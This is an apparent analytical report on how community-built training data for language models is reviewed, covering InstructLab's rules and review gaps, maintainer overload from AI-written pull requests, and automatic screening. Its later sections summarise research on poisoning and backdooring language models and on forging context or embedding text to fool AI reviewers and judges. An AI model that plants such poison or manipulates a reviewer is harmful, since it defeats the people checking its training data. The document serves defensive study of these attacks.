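The project stopped accepting jokes and poems because it received so many of them and the maintainers could not agree on which were good. Puns often depend on nuances that only native speakers of English catch, and the maintainers realised that they might be biasing the model unintentionally. The project never fully updated its guides to reflect the change. The archived skills guide says that poems are not accepted, but it still includes "Write me a limerick" as an example of a skill and lists song lyrics among the welcome kinds of writing.

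InstructLab did not accept code, because other models specialised in it. The ban also covered configuration files and command-line snippets. Outsiders could not contribute mathematics either, because InstructLab counted it among the foundational skills, also called core skills, which were closed to them.

InstructLab restricted knowledge contributions even more tightly, accepting them only in a limited private beta and only with Wikipedia articles as sources. A May 2024 version of its instructions capped them at 50 for the initial release. Wikipedia's open licence and public revision history make a submission easier to check. However, the guides listed medicine, law and finance among the welcome subjects, and Wikipedia is rarely the best source for those.

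InstructLab excluded a longer list of topics from both skills and knowledge, including violence, discrimination, political campaigning, confidential company documents and anything that would help automate decisions about a person's rights. On religion, medicine and finance, it accepted facts but not advocacy or advice. A contributor could state how many Christians live in Nepal but not argue for or against Christianity, and could explain how mammals breathe but not give tailored medical advice.

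This is a practical way to keep disputes out of a shared model, but some judgements about values remain. One skill in the archive teaches the model to rewrite technical text in more inclusive language, replacing "blacklist" with "denylist", for example. Some users would welcome that and others would object, and the written rules don't include a reason for accepting this skill while treating jokes as too subjective.

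### What the checks left out

The automatic scan had a large gap because it covered the file submitted with a knowledge contribution but not the document linked to it. The file held questions and short extracts, while the full document sat in a repository that the contributor controlled. InstructLab acknowledged the gap in its documentation and planned to fix it in a later version.

The full document matters more than the extracts because the teacher model uses it to write the training examples. Each contribution specified an exact version of the document, so a contributor couldn't quietly replace it after the review. But to check that a supposed Wikipedia article matched Wikipedia, a triager would have had to compare the two, and the triage guide doesn't include that step.

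None of the documented checks looked for backdoors or hidden triggers. The scan covered three kinds of objectionable text, and a backdoor may contain none of them. The build instructions list tests of general knowledge, conversation, and the newly added skills and facts. They set a target for candidate builds of about 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, but no target for refusals. The last step before publication was to chat with the model and check that it behaved as the builder expected. Dataloop's *Granite 3.0 8b Lab Community*, a third-party summary of one community model, warns that the model had not undergone safety alignment.

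The project's documented defence against a deliberate attack depended on a triager or an approver noticing something odd in the seed examples. The project may have run other tests without documenting them.

Reviewers also appear to have missed plain mistakes. The archive contains 11 files of reasoning skills, all credited to IBM. A question in one file asks which product sold best in each of four regions. The model answer names Product A for the North, although Product B leads there with $12,000 and the question itself reveals this. Another question in the same file asks on which of three days a group of people bought the least fruit. The answer adds up the fruit for each person instead of each day and gives day 3, when the group bought 17 pieces, although they bought 10 on day 1.

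The instructions for contributors contain a similar mistake. In a worked example about the constellation Phoenix, the question is how far away a certain galaxy is, but the sample answer gives its diameter. The correct distance, 12.7 million light years, is in the extract directly above.

These are small errors, but the teacher model was supposed to imitate such examples many times over. They also came from within the project, in a branch that outsiders could not change and in the text meant to show newcomers how to contribute. Closing part of the taxonomy to outsiders therefore reduces the risk of attack but does little to prevent mistakes, so somebody still has to check the arithmetic.

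### What remained at the end

On 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that it would separate its components and become mainly a framework for developers who tune models. The tools for generating data and for training moved to repositories run by a Red Hat team. InstructLab said the changes were meant to keep up with evolving technical needs, make the software easier to maintain and let each part develop independently. In the announcement, it thanked people for their contributions and did not mention any problem with the number or quality of contributions or the work of reviewing them. Seven days later, the taxonomy repository became a read-only archive.

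One earlier document, a February 2025 proposal to revise the taxonomy, touches on the same change of direction. Santamaria (2025) listed as an issue that the taxonomy's structure had been designed for submissions to the shared project, while some users worked with a taxonomy on their own machines. The proposal doesn't say that the project should stop taking contributions, and treating it as the cause of the change would be a guess.

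The archived tree holds five contributed entries.

| Entry | Kind | Username |
|---|---|---|
| Listing synonyms | Skill | yanpliu |
| Rewriting complex text simply | Skill | aliciaibm |
| Inclusive technical language | Skill | imstilllearning |
| Fans of Taylor Swift | Knowledge | mairin |
| The black-capped chickadee | Knowledge | juliadenham |

Even these five may not all have come from outsiders. One username contains "ibm". The two people credited with the knowledge entries are also credited with worked examples in the project's own instructions, which suggests they were close to the project. The archive doesn't identify anyone's employer, so it's unclear how many of the five came from outsiders.

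InstructLab does not appear to have published totals for the contributions it received, accepted or later removed. GitHub, which hosted the repository, numbers issues and pull requests in a single series, and a taxonomy pull request from May 2025 was number 1406. The project had therefore received at most about 1,400 pull requests by then. The number of contributions must be lower, because the series also includes problem reports, documentation changes and automatic software updates. Ecosyste.ms counts 33 of these automatic updates over the repository's life.

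Contributors had to fork, or copy, the taxonomy repository before submitting anything, so the number of forks is another hint about interest. Ecosyste.ms lists 1,271 forks of the taxonomy and only 290 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, but 455 forks and 1,417 stars for InstructLab's main software package. Most likely, many people forked the taxonomy in order to contribute, although some probably only wanted to train their own model.

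IBM had started to count pull requests. Asghar (2024), in *taxonomy tracking*, described a script for recording how many were open, how many awaited triage or changes, and how many had been rejected by triagers, but not how many had been accepted.

Dividing the five surviving entries by 1,400 would not give an acceptance rate, because some accepted entries seem to have disappeared. A diagram in the repository, described as showing a subset of the taxonomy, includes an entry on the constellation Phoenix that is missing from the final tree. The build instructions also add a ready-made "community data set" to the new training data. They don't describe its contents, which may include material from earlier contributions. The final tree is therefore not a reliable list of what the community models trained on, and a project that wants to trace a fault to its source would need to keep a better one.

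### Projects that share the decision

Super-NaturalInstructions (Wang, Mishra et al., 2022) relied on peer review for its 1,616 language tasks, each with written instructions and examples. Researchers have used the collection both to train and to test models. Contributors submitted tasks as pull requests, as in InstructLab, and an automatic test checked for missing fields, duplicate examples and badly unbalanced answers. One or two other expert contributors then reviewed each task and asked for revisions until they were satisfied, usually after four to six rounds. Crowdworkers later commented on the English instructions.

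Reviewers on that project routinely gave contributors reasons, because each round consisted of requests for specific changes. This suited people who worked in the field and wanted the collection to succeed. It would work less well against a hostile contributor, who could recruit a friendly reviewer or fix only the problems the reviewers noticed.

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) describes BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors. Contributors also submitted their tasks as pull requests, which were reviewed in public. BIG-bench collects tests, not training data, and its files carry a marker string so that developers can keep them out of training sets. This makes contested subjects easier to accept. For example, some tasks measure social bias and need examples of the stereotypes that InstructLab told contributors to avoid. A project could likewise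 refuse sensitive material as training data but accept it as a test.

OpenAssistant gave volunteers much more of the work. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues report that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Some volunteers wrote requests or answers, while others rated messages for spam and quality and ranked competing answers to the same request. The system combined these judgements to decide which conversations should continue, and moderators could remove messages.

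OpenAssistant, which finished collecting data in 2023, handled disagreement differently from InstructLab. When two people wrote different answers to a question, the project could keep both and record which one volunteers preferred, so a dispute over a joke didn't have to end in a ban on jokes. But the preferences were only those of the people who chose to take part. Roughly nine in ten of the volunteers who answered the project's survey were men, and half were 26 or younger. A coordinated group could also have voted for its own answers.

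Marin, an open laboratory launched in 2025 and led from Stanford University, invites outsiders to take part in the research behind a model. A contributor proposes an experiment as a public issue and submits the code as a pull request. Reviewers examine the plan before the project uses computing power to run the experiment, and failed experiments stay on the public record.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish a reinforcement learning environment under their own account. An environment is a set of tasks and a program that scores a model's attempts at them. Whoever trains a model decides which environments to use, so publishing one doesn't add it to a shared model. The company therefore doesn't have to judge every submission, but users have to inspect what they download, because an environment is software that runs on their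 computers.

| Project | What outsiders submit | Who has the final say | How it handles contested content |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructLab | Skills and knowledge | Approvers from the sponsoring companies | Excludes whole topics |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Tasks for training and testing | Expert contributors acting as reviewers | Revises the task until reviewers are satisfied |
| BIG-bench | Tests | The project's organisers | Accepts it as a test and marks it for exclusion from training |
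| OpenAssistant | Messages, ratings and rankings | Volunteers' combined ratings, with moderators | Keeps rival answers and ranks them |
| Marin | Experiments and code | The project's maintainers | Tests competing ideas in public |
| Environments Hub | Training environments | Whoever trains a model | Publishes it and leaves the choice to users |

InstructLab asked triagers to give as much information as possible when they rejected a skill. Its template replies invited contributors to comment if they had questions, and sometimes to resubmit in another form. Neither its taxonomy guides nor the papers on Super-NaturalInstructions, BIG-bench and OpenAssistant describe a formal appeal. An appeal to someone other than the original approver would be easy to add. It would be most useful for topics that a project excludes because its reviewers can't agree, since those decisions are most likely to reflect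 the reviewers' own tastes.

A rejected contributor can also fork the project, which gives maintainers a reason to be fair. InstructLab allowed this and suggested that people add private skills to their own copies. A fork included all of the text, but contributors had to find their own machine to produce a model from it. InstructLab warned that retraining might need a lot of computing power, and its own builders used a machine with eight A100s, which are expensive data-centre processors.

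## Matching the number of submissions to the people who can review them

Rules about what to accept help only if reviewers have time to apply them. InstructLab does not appear to have published figures on its triage team's queue, so the best evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from open-source software in 2026, where maintainers have been struggling with large numbers of AI-written pull requests. That evidence concerns code and applies to training data only by analogy.

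The analogy is weakest where programs can screen submissions before people do. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, run 200 automatic jobs on every pull request, and nobody has to look at a request until it passes them all. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that pull requests have therefore not been a problem for curl. A program can check the format of a file of questions and answers, but there is no equivalent of running the code to see whether it works. However, a skill of five questions takes much less time to read than a thousand lines of code.

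### The load on maintainers

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) presents a Red Hat-sponsored survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated work that the contributor probably didn't check. The estimate was 31% for projects with more than 50 contributors. Among all maintainers, 59% said contributions had increased, compared with 69% in these larger projects. In the larger projects, 64% said reviews now took longer, and burnout was the most common concern, at 63%.

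These figures are impressions. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% estimate comes from 111 people. The foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat. People with a slop problem probably had more reason to answer.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or label. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 requests. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level until the study period ended in July.

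Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged requests, and two of them, the machine-learning library Transformers and a Python package called Click, accounted for 42% of those requests. This is a lower bound, since many maintainers may close bad requests without using any of these words. But it suggests that bad requests are concentrated in a small number of well-known projects.

Maintainers, bots or the contributors themselves closed 97.9% of the flagged requests without acceptance, half of them within about six and a half hours. Raskin and colleagues selected the requests by a label that maintainers put on work they don't want, so a high percentage is unsurprising. Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the outset in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

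The researchers also recorded the maintainers' reasons for flagging or closing each request, sometimes more than one. Most of the common reasons have an equivalent in training data.

| Reason | Requests | Equivalent for a skill or piece of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | The same |
| Makes no sense to the maintainer | 122 | Answers that don't fit the questions |
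| Looks AI-generated | 117 | The same |
| Adds nothing of value | 92 | A skill the model already has |
| Ignores the contribution guidelines | 88 | Too few examples or no file of sources |
| The author's profile | 82 | The same |
| Duplicates another open request | 76 | A second skill for the same task |
| No evidence of testing | 67 | No sample of the current model's answers |
| Does not fix the problem | 64 | Wrong answers |
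| Fails to build | 42 | None |

Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases. Raskin and colleagues write that this was true of most requests, but by their own count it was about a quarter. The two largest projects accounted for 339 of the 439. Maintainers there gave no reason for roughly 45% of flagged requests, compared with about 10% elsewhere. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, though those projects may have decided not to answer slop. Either way, an honest beginner whose request they mistook for slop would learn nothing from the rejection.

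*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) also found an effect on occasional contributors, using a broader sample of more than 2 million pull requests and problem reports from 294 projects. The study compared 2025 with an estimate of what would have happened if earlier trends had continued. Projects received more pull requests than estimated and accepted a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18.18% lower than expected. The method can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in 2025, but the result matches what maintainers describe.

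### How a queue grows

Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the change from a maintainer's perspective. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

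A queue can grow quickly even when reviewers almost keep up. If a submissions arrive each week and the reviewers can handle r of them, the number waiting after t weeks is

Q(t) = Q(0) + (a − r) · t

If a project receives 40 submissions a week and reviews 30, a queue that starts empty will hold 520 submissions after a year. The reviewers will have dealt with three-quarters of all submissions, but a new contributor at the back of the queue will wait more than 17 weeks for an answer.

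If a quarter of the submissions are slop, as in the Linux Foundation's survey, the other 30 are just as many as the reviewers can handle. But if recognising each piece of slop takes a quarter as long as a full review, the reviewers face the equivalent of 32.5 reviews a week. Even if they sort out all the slop first, 130 genuine submissions will be waiting at the end of the year.

Reviewing capacity also has to exceed the average number of arrivals, because reviewers can't save up spare time from quiet weeks. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue with random arrivals, the average number of submissions waiting or under review is a/(r − a), where a is the average number of arrivals per week and r is the average number reviewers can handle per week. With 30 arrivals a week, that average is 10 if reviewers can handle 33 and 30 if they can handle 31. If they can handle only 30, the queue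 has no stable average and tends to keep growing. A project therefore needs some spare reviewing time, even though it will look wasteful in quiet weeks.

The most direct remedy is to find more reviewers, which requires money or volunteers. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees DataFusion and many other projects, brought in about $2.4 million in 2024, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Most of the remedies projects have tried in 2026 limit the number of submissions instead.

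### Caps on open requests

In June 2026, GitHub (2026) gave maintainers a setting that limits how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. Anyone who reaches the limit must close a pull request or wait for a maintainer to decide on one before opening another. Drafts do not count toward the limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. DataFusion set its limit at three.

The effect of a cap depends on who is submitting. Suppose 40 submissions arrive each week from a new group of people, who send everything at once and don't return. The table shows what a cap of three would do if reviewers still handle 30 a week.

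| Who sends the 40 submissions | Number that get through each week | Waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people send one each and 2 send ten each | 26 | 0 |
| 18 people send one each, 4 send three each and 1 sends ten | 33 | 156 |
| 40 people send one each | 40 | 520 |
| As in the first row, but the 2 heavy senders use four accounts each | 40 | 520 |

The cap works better if the same people return every week, because their unanswered requests prevent them from sending more. The queue can then never exceed three times the number of accounts, so a queue of 520 would require at least 174 accounts.

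In Raskin and colleagues' data, people who send many requests seem to be only part of the problem. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 authors. The most active author opened 52, but the median was one. Even a rule that allowed each author only one flagged request across all the projects during the study would have stopped only 712 requests, or 40%. A cap of three open requests per project would have stopped fewer.

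GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* acknowledges that the cap also doesn't stop people who send a few requests each to hundreds of projects. The article quotes maintainers who like the feature, including one from AutoGPT who said it made them want to review pull requests again, but GitHub chose whom to quote. DataFusion's queue was still growing in December despite its cap and several other changes, though it might have grown faster without them.

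For a community-built model, a cap on submissions would mainly burden productive experts. A linguist with twenty good skills ready for a small language would have to submit them three at a time or ask for an exemption. That small burden seems acceptable, since a cap also makes it a little harder for one person to supply a large part of the training data.

### Restrictions on who may submit

A project can go further and stop accepting submissions from outsiders. Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers restrict pull requests to collaborators, people they have already added to the project. PocketBase has temporarily used this restriction against what it called LLM spam, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). The restriction works immediately, but it would defeat the purpose of a community-built model.

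Some projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, take the less drastic step of requiring an existing member to vouch for each newcomer before that person may contribute. This favours people who already know somebody in the project. It also moves some of the work to the members, who have to judge a stranger instead of a submission and may vouch too readily for someone friendly.

Other projects want people to discuss an idea before they do the work. Docusaurus, which makes software for building documentation websites, adopted this rule after receiving unrequested changes of about a thousand lines. The rule adds a delay and somebody has to read the proposals, but it could still save a lot of time for training data. Before writing any examples, a contributor could send a one-sentence proposal for a skill that lists synonyms, and a maintainer could reply that the model already does this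 well. The maintainer would need to agree to the proposal, because a link to an existing discussion proves little. Two-thirds of the slop requests that Raskin and colleagues examined already had a link to a related issue.

### Less effort for careless authors

Lamb used to believe that anyone who had made the effort to learn DataFusion and write a change deserved a careful review. That stopped making sense once a short instruction to an AI agent could produce a pull request. Lamb now tries to match the reviewer's effort to the author's. DataFusion's maintainers close pull requests more readily when the author leaves review comments unanswered or replies with unedited AI output. They use a script to identify unusually prolific authors and decline pull requests from agents that work without meaningful human oversight.

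The maintainers of Vitest, a software testing tool, use a simpler version of this idea. They label a fully automated request "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. An honest contributor only has to write one short reply to keep the request open.

Such rules can go wrong when an author is merely slow, and effort is especially hard to judge in training data. A pharmacist might spend an hour writing five questions and answers about drug interactions, and a language model could write five similar ones in seconds, but both files would be short and tidy. A reviewer could ask each author why one of the answers is correct, but a contributor could have a model answer that question too. Effort is also, at best, a rough guide to whether the answers are right.

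### Ending rewards

curl's difficulties were with security reports, not pull requests. From April 2019, the project paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities, and by the time the programme ended in January 2026 it had confirmed 87 and paid out more than $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the figure was below 5%. Each false report can take a lot of time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate of two to eight hours per report for open-source maintainers. At a success rate of 5%, a maintainer would spend between 40 and 160 hours for each real vulnerability.

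Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the project's bounty payments so that people would have no financial reason to invent reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by April 2026, Stenberg said curl had stopped receiving AI slop reports and was getting more and more very good ones, almost all written with the help of AI. Ending the payments may have caused the improvement, but AI systems also became better at finding vulnerabilities during those months, and it's impossible to separate the two effects from one project's experience. Ending a bounty may also drive away some skilled researchers who look for flaws only when paid.

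A project that collects training data may create similar incentives without paying anyone. Practitioners quoted by Afroz and colleagues describe people who collect accepted pull requests to improve their CVs. Publicly ranking contributors by how many of their skills are accepted would encourage the same behaviour, so it would be safer to thank people without counting their contributions.

### Newcomers and honest users of AI

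Lamb's *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (October 2026) gives priority to pull requests from people who use the software, from earlier contributors and from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history, and to those that other contributors have already approved. Lamb admits that newcomers need accepted work to build a record and a record to get their work reviewed, but expects motivated people to find a way.

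Afroz and colleagues are more worried. Open-source projects recruit their future maintainers from among their newcomers, so a project that keeps newcomers out to protect its reviewers may eventually run short of reviewers. A community-built model could suffer much sooner, because the people with the most useful knowledge to add might be nurses, farmers or speakers of a small language, many of whom have never used GitHub. Ranking contributors by account age and past contributions would put these people last, behind programmers whose knowledge the model probably already has. A maintainer could reserve some of each week's reviews for first-time contributors and choose among them at random, so that every newcomer has a chance of a review.

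Ranking people by their history also assumes that most unfamiliar AI-assisted work is bad, and some maintainers disagree. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that 80% of its incoming pull requests involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) writes that the early attempts mostly covered up symptoms, but that over the past year the changes have come much closer to being right. De Icaza values even imperfect patches because each one comes from somebody who ran into a real problem. AI tools review every patch before de Icaza reads it line by line, and de Icaza concedes that this would be hard to scale in a project with overstretched maintainers.

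De Icaza also had a tested bug fix rejected by the game engine project Godot after he disclosed that AI had helped to write it. A rule like Godot's penalises people for honesty. Only 13.9% of slop requests disclosed AI use, which suggests that such a rule would miss most of the people it is meant to stop, if disclosure is as rare elsewhere. InstructLab's ban on answers that a language model had obviously written would have had the same weakness, because contributors could comply by making the model's use less obvious.

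Of the 119 people who answered the Linux Foundation's question about policy on AI-assisted work, 35% said their project formally allowed it, 10% said their project banned it, 23% planned to write a policy, and 32% had no policy and no plans for one. CNCF (2026), the foundation that supports many cloud software projects, reports that more than half of those projects' maintainers want contributors always to disclose AI assistance, but very few automatically reject suspected AI work. Contributors are more likely to disclose AI assistance honestly if it leads to a closer look instead of a rejection. For training data, a maintainer would want to know about AI assistance anyway, to check the terms of the model used.

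### Why trusted accounts are not enough

Most of these remedies give more freedom to people with a good record. In October 2026, GitHub began letting projects automatically lift the cap for accounts that are old enough or have enough accepted pull requests. This saves reviewers time, but Chiang points out that two of the best-known attacks on open-source software came through accounts their projects already trusted.

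The first involved xz, a compression program used in most Linux systems. An account under the name Jia Tan sent useful changes for about two years and became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, it published versions of xz that contained a backdoor. Part of the malicious code was in the archive that users downloaded but not in the project's public repository. The rest was hidden in files that looked like test data. A developer outside the project discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins had become slightly slower.

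The attackers behind Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in 2025, needed no such patience. The worm spread through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions of their packages. The developers were honest, but their good records offered no protection once the worm had their credentials.

Two-person approval, which requires a second maintainer to agree to each release, would have helped only in some circumstances. The only other maintainer of xz was an overworked volunteer who had come to trust the attacker. If that person had read only the public repository, they would have missed the code that was only in the archive. They could have found it by rebuilding the archive from the public files and comparing the two, but they might still have missed the disguised test files.

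Requiring a second approval for changes to the repository would not have stopped Shai-Hulud, because the worm published directly to npm. A second approval before publication would have blocked an infected version unless the worm had both people's credentials or the second person approved it without looking. npm has since added support for this kind of check. According to GitHub, which owns npm, developers can now create credentials that let an automated process prepare a release for review.

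A community-built model has a similar gap between what reviewers approve and what users receive. Reviewers approve files in a repository, but the model trains on whatever the person running the build has copied to the build machine. The second person should therefore use a program to compare the files on that machine with the accepted ones just before training. This takes little time and would detect changes made after review by a dishonest builder or someone using a stolen account. It would not detect a poisoned contribution that the reviewers had accepted in good faith.

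A second full review of every accepted contribution takes much more work. In the example of 40 submissions a week, suppose a third pass the first review and need a second. The week's submissions then require about 53 reviews, and a team that can do 30 will finish only 22 or 23 submissions. After a year, 910 submissions are waiting instead of 520. A maintainer who wants two people to read everything the model trains on will need to recruit more reviewers or let in fewer than 22 submissions a week.

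## What automatic checks and human reviewers catch

Few projects have enough reviewers for two people to read every submission carefully, so most use programs for part of the screening. How much this helps depends on a check's detection rate, which is the share of bad submissions it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of good ones it flags. Quick checks usually run first, and people read what is left.

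### Format, duplicates and personal data

Format checks, like the one InstructLab used, can reject files that are incomplete or contain invisible characters a human reader wouldn't notice, but they can't assess the answers.

A duplicate check compares each submission with earlier ones. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, a program can split each text into overlapping runs of three words and calculate

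J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two sets of runs. J is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. "Give two synonyms for attend" and "Give two synonyms for arrive" have four different runs between them and share two, so J is 0.5. Both could be good seed examples for the same skill, so a project needs a looser limit within a contribution than between contributions. A thorough paraphrase can score close to 0 and escape.

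Checks that compare a new submission with earlier ones should include those that were rejected. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a study of add-ons for AI agents, found that attackers republished the same malicious files under new names and new authors.

Filters for personal data look for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, and some use a trained model to recognise names. They can miss a medical letter that names nobody but could identify the patient by mentioning a rare disease, a small village and a date. They also tend to flag harmless text, such as a biography of a dead politician. Abuse filters score text for hate, threats or sexual content. They also misjudge context, and may flag a history lesson that quotes a slur or pass a poisoned example that is politely worded.

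In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight attacks in which every training example looked harmless by itself. Basic content moderation of the data detected none of them.

### Licences and facts

An automatic licence check compares a contributor's declared licence with a list of acceptable ones. It can also search the submission for passages from known copyrighted works. Neither step shows that the contributor had the right to share the text, because that depends on where the text came from.

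Fact-checking against a source is more useful. A program breaks an answer into claims, finds the relevant passages in the source, and uses a language model to check whether the passages support each claim. This should catch errors like the one in InstructLab's instructions, where the answer gave a galaxy's diameter instead of its distance. For arithmetic, a program can redo the calculation.

But like LAB's check on its teacher, this one passes any false claim that is already in the source document. It also passes answers that are accurate but selective, such as one that lists a product's three advantages but doesn't mention that it was recalled. Comparing the document with an independent source would help catch false claims but would do little to catch selective answers.

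### Looking for unusual examples

Statistical filters can catch poisoned examples without a description of the attack, provided those examples are unusual. The filters usually convert each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning or style, then flag examples that lie far from the others or form a suspicious cluster.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three such filters in a setting close to a community-built model. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples. Each poisoned example paired a request for a question on some topic with a sensible question as the answer, to make the trained model reveal questions that other people had contributed. In the most affected model, 50 such examples raised the share of questions reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%. This leak matters little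 to a project that publishes its training data, but its filters would face the same problem with other poisoned examples that read well.

The researchers ran each filter on the requests, on the answers and on both together, and set it to flag the most unusual 2%. Five of the nine combinations found no poisoned examples. The best found 38.8% of them, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

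Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate text before they ran the filters, so repetition may not have been used as a clue. Their figures imply that the 100 poisoned examples contained only about five different requests. A simple count of repeated requests might have exposed the attack, although an attacker who expected this could vary the wording.

A filter that works well against one poisoning attack may do nothing against another. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) tested attacks on text classifiers in which the trigger is a writing style. On a set of news articles, a clustering filter called CUBE cut the success rate of eight attacks to 22% or less. Four others still succeeded between 35% and 97% of the time, and three of those succeeded at least as often as they did without the filter.

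Some filters compare new data with a small set that people have already verified. *SAGE* (2026) reports that five of these filters failed even when less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned. If a project used its accepted contributions as the verified set, one bad contribution could therefore weaken the screening of all later ones.

Filters can also flag clean data. *GradSentry* (2026) included a test on entirely clean data, and its results suggest that clustering methods may still sort some examples into an abnormal group. Most of a project's submissions are presumably honest, so a maintainer should test any filter on clean data before relying on it.

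Even a high detection rate doesn't guarantee safety. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for pairs of images and text that caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples, with 5.4% false alarms. Most attacks had little effect after filtering, but one succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% before filtering. This fits the evidence that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to work, whatever their share of the data.

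### A language model as judge

A language model can read each example and grade it against written criteria, as the teacher does in LAB. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that such judges are a workable substitute for people in basic checks of quality and safety, but it did not test them against anyone trying to fool them.

How well automatic checks and human reviewers catch poisoned contributions depends mostly on whether the text shows visible signs of poisoning. The table combines Furukawa and Oprea's results with detection rates from Draganov and colleagues, whose Phantom Transfer attack hides a preference in ordinary short answers.

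| Poison | What the judge knew about the attack | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd trigger word, "BadMagick" | Nothing | 100% | 6.0% |
| Questions about Israeli dishes | Full description | 100% | 0% |
| Sensible mathematics questions | Nothing | 4.1% | About 4.6% |
| Phantom Transfer | Nothing | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |
| Phantom Transfer | Full description | 1.4% to 5.8% | Not stated |

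In the mathematics test, the judge did slightly worse than picking examples at random. With Phantom Transfer, the uninformed judge flagged a larger share of the clean data than of the poisoned data, so a maintainer who removed the flagged examples would have been left with a higher proportion of poisoned data.

A judge may do better if it reads the whole dataset and looks for patterns across examples. Egler and colleagues gave this task to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. When it could only read the data, it detected 23.1% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate and 43.1% at a 5% rate. When it could also use other methods, including testing the model before and after training, it detected 56.2% at the 1% rate.

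Those figures rest on a small sample. The researchers ran 100 audits of harmless datasets, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If they had allowed none, the best-equipped agent's detection rate would have fallen from 56.2% to 6.2%. Much stronger models have appeared since, and a maintainer should test a current one before assuming it would do as badly. But a stronger model helps only if the text contains evidence to find, and in Phantom Transfer even a full description of the attack made little difference.

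### Text that sways an AI reviewer

AI reviewers often see information beyond the submission itself, such as the author's name, a description of the change or the results of earlier checks, and this can affect their verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same code with different surrounding text. Llama 3.3's detection rate for vulnerabilities in C and C++ was 41 percentage points higher when it was told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it was told the code was safe.

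Author reputation had mixed effects. The open models found fewer vulnerabilities in code attributed to a principal security engineer than in the same code attributed to a junior developer. GPT 5.2 was slightly stricter when the code was attributed to the engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked almost unaffected on average, but its verdict changed in 12 cases in one direction and 15 in the other.

Greater suspicion did not make the models more accurate. The text around the code mainly changed how readily they raised an alarm. In the author experiment, only 49% to 55% of their warnings were correct, about the same as guessing, since half of the code in the test was vulnerable. The test was hard because each vulnerable piece had a harmless counterpart and the models could give only a ten-word explanation.

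An attacker can exploit this. Shahriar and colleagues forged information about a change, including a report of an earlier scan, and suppressed up to 97% of the vulnerabilities a model had previously detected. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises similar work by Alexopoulos and others, who hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems by repeatedly refining the descriptions of the changes. Cruder versions sometimes backfired because the models treated them as a warning sign. The paper also cites a contrary result by Thornton, in which misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples. Both results may be right, because a fixed comment is a weaker attack than text that an attacker keeps refining.

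Submitted text can also tell the judge what score to give. In tests of this and related attacks, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that vulnerability depended on the model's family as well as its size. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time on a small Gemma model and 72.3% on one almost seven times larger.

Telling the judge to ignore such text is a weak defence. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which removing comments that nobody could verify worked better than instructing the model to distrust them. A project can likewise hide the contributor's name, description and claims about earlier checks from the judge. But the judge has to read the questions and answers to assess them, so an attacker could still put a message there. A judge's approval should therefore never be enough to accept a contribution, but its flags are still useful for deciding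 what people should examine closely.

### People trying to spot poison

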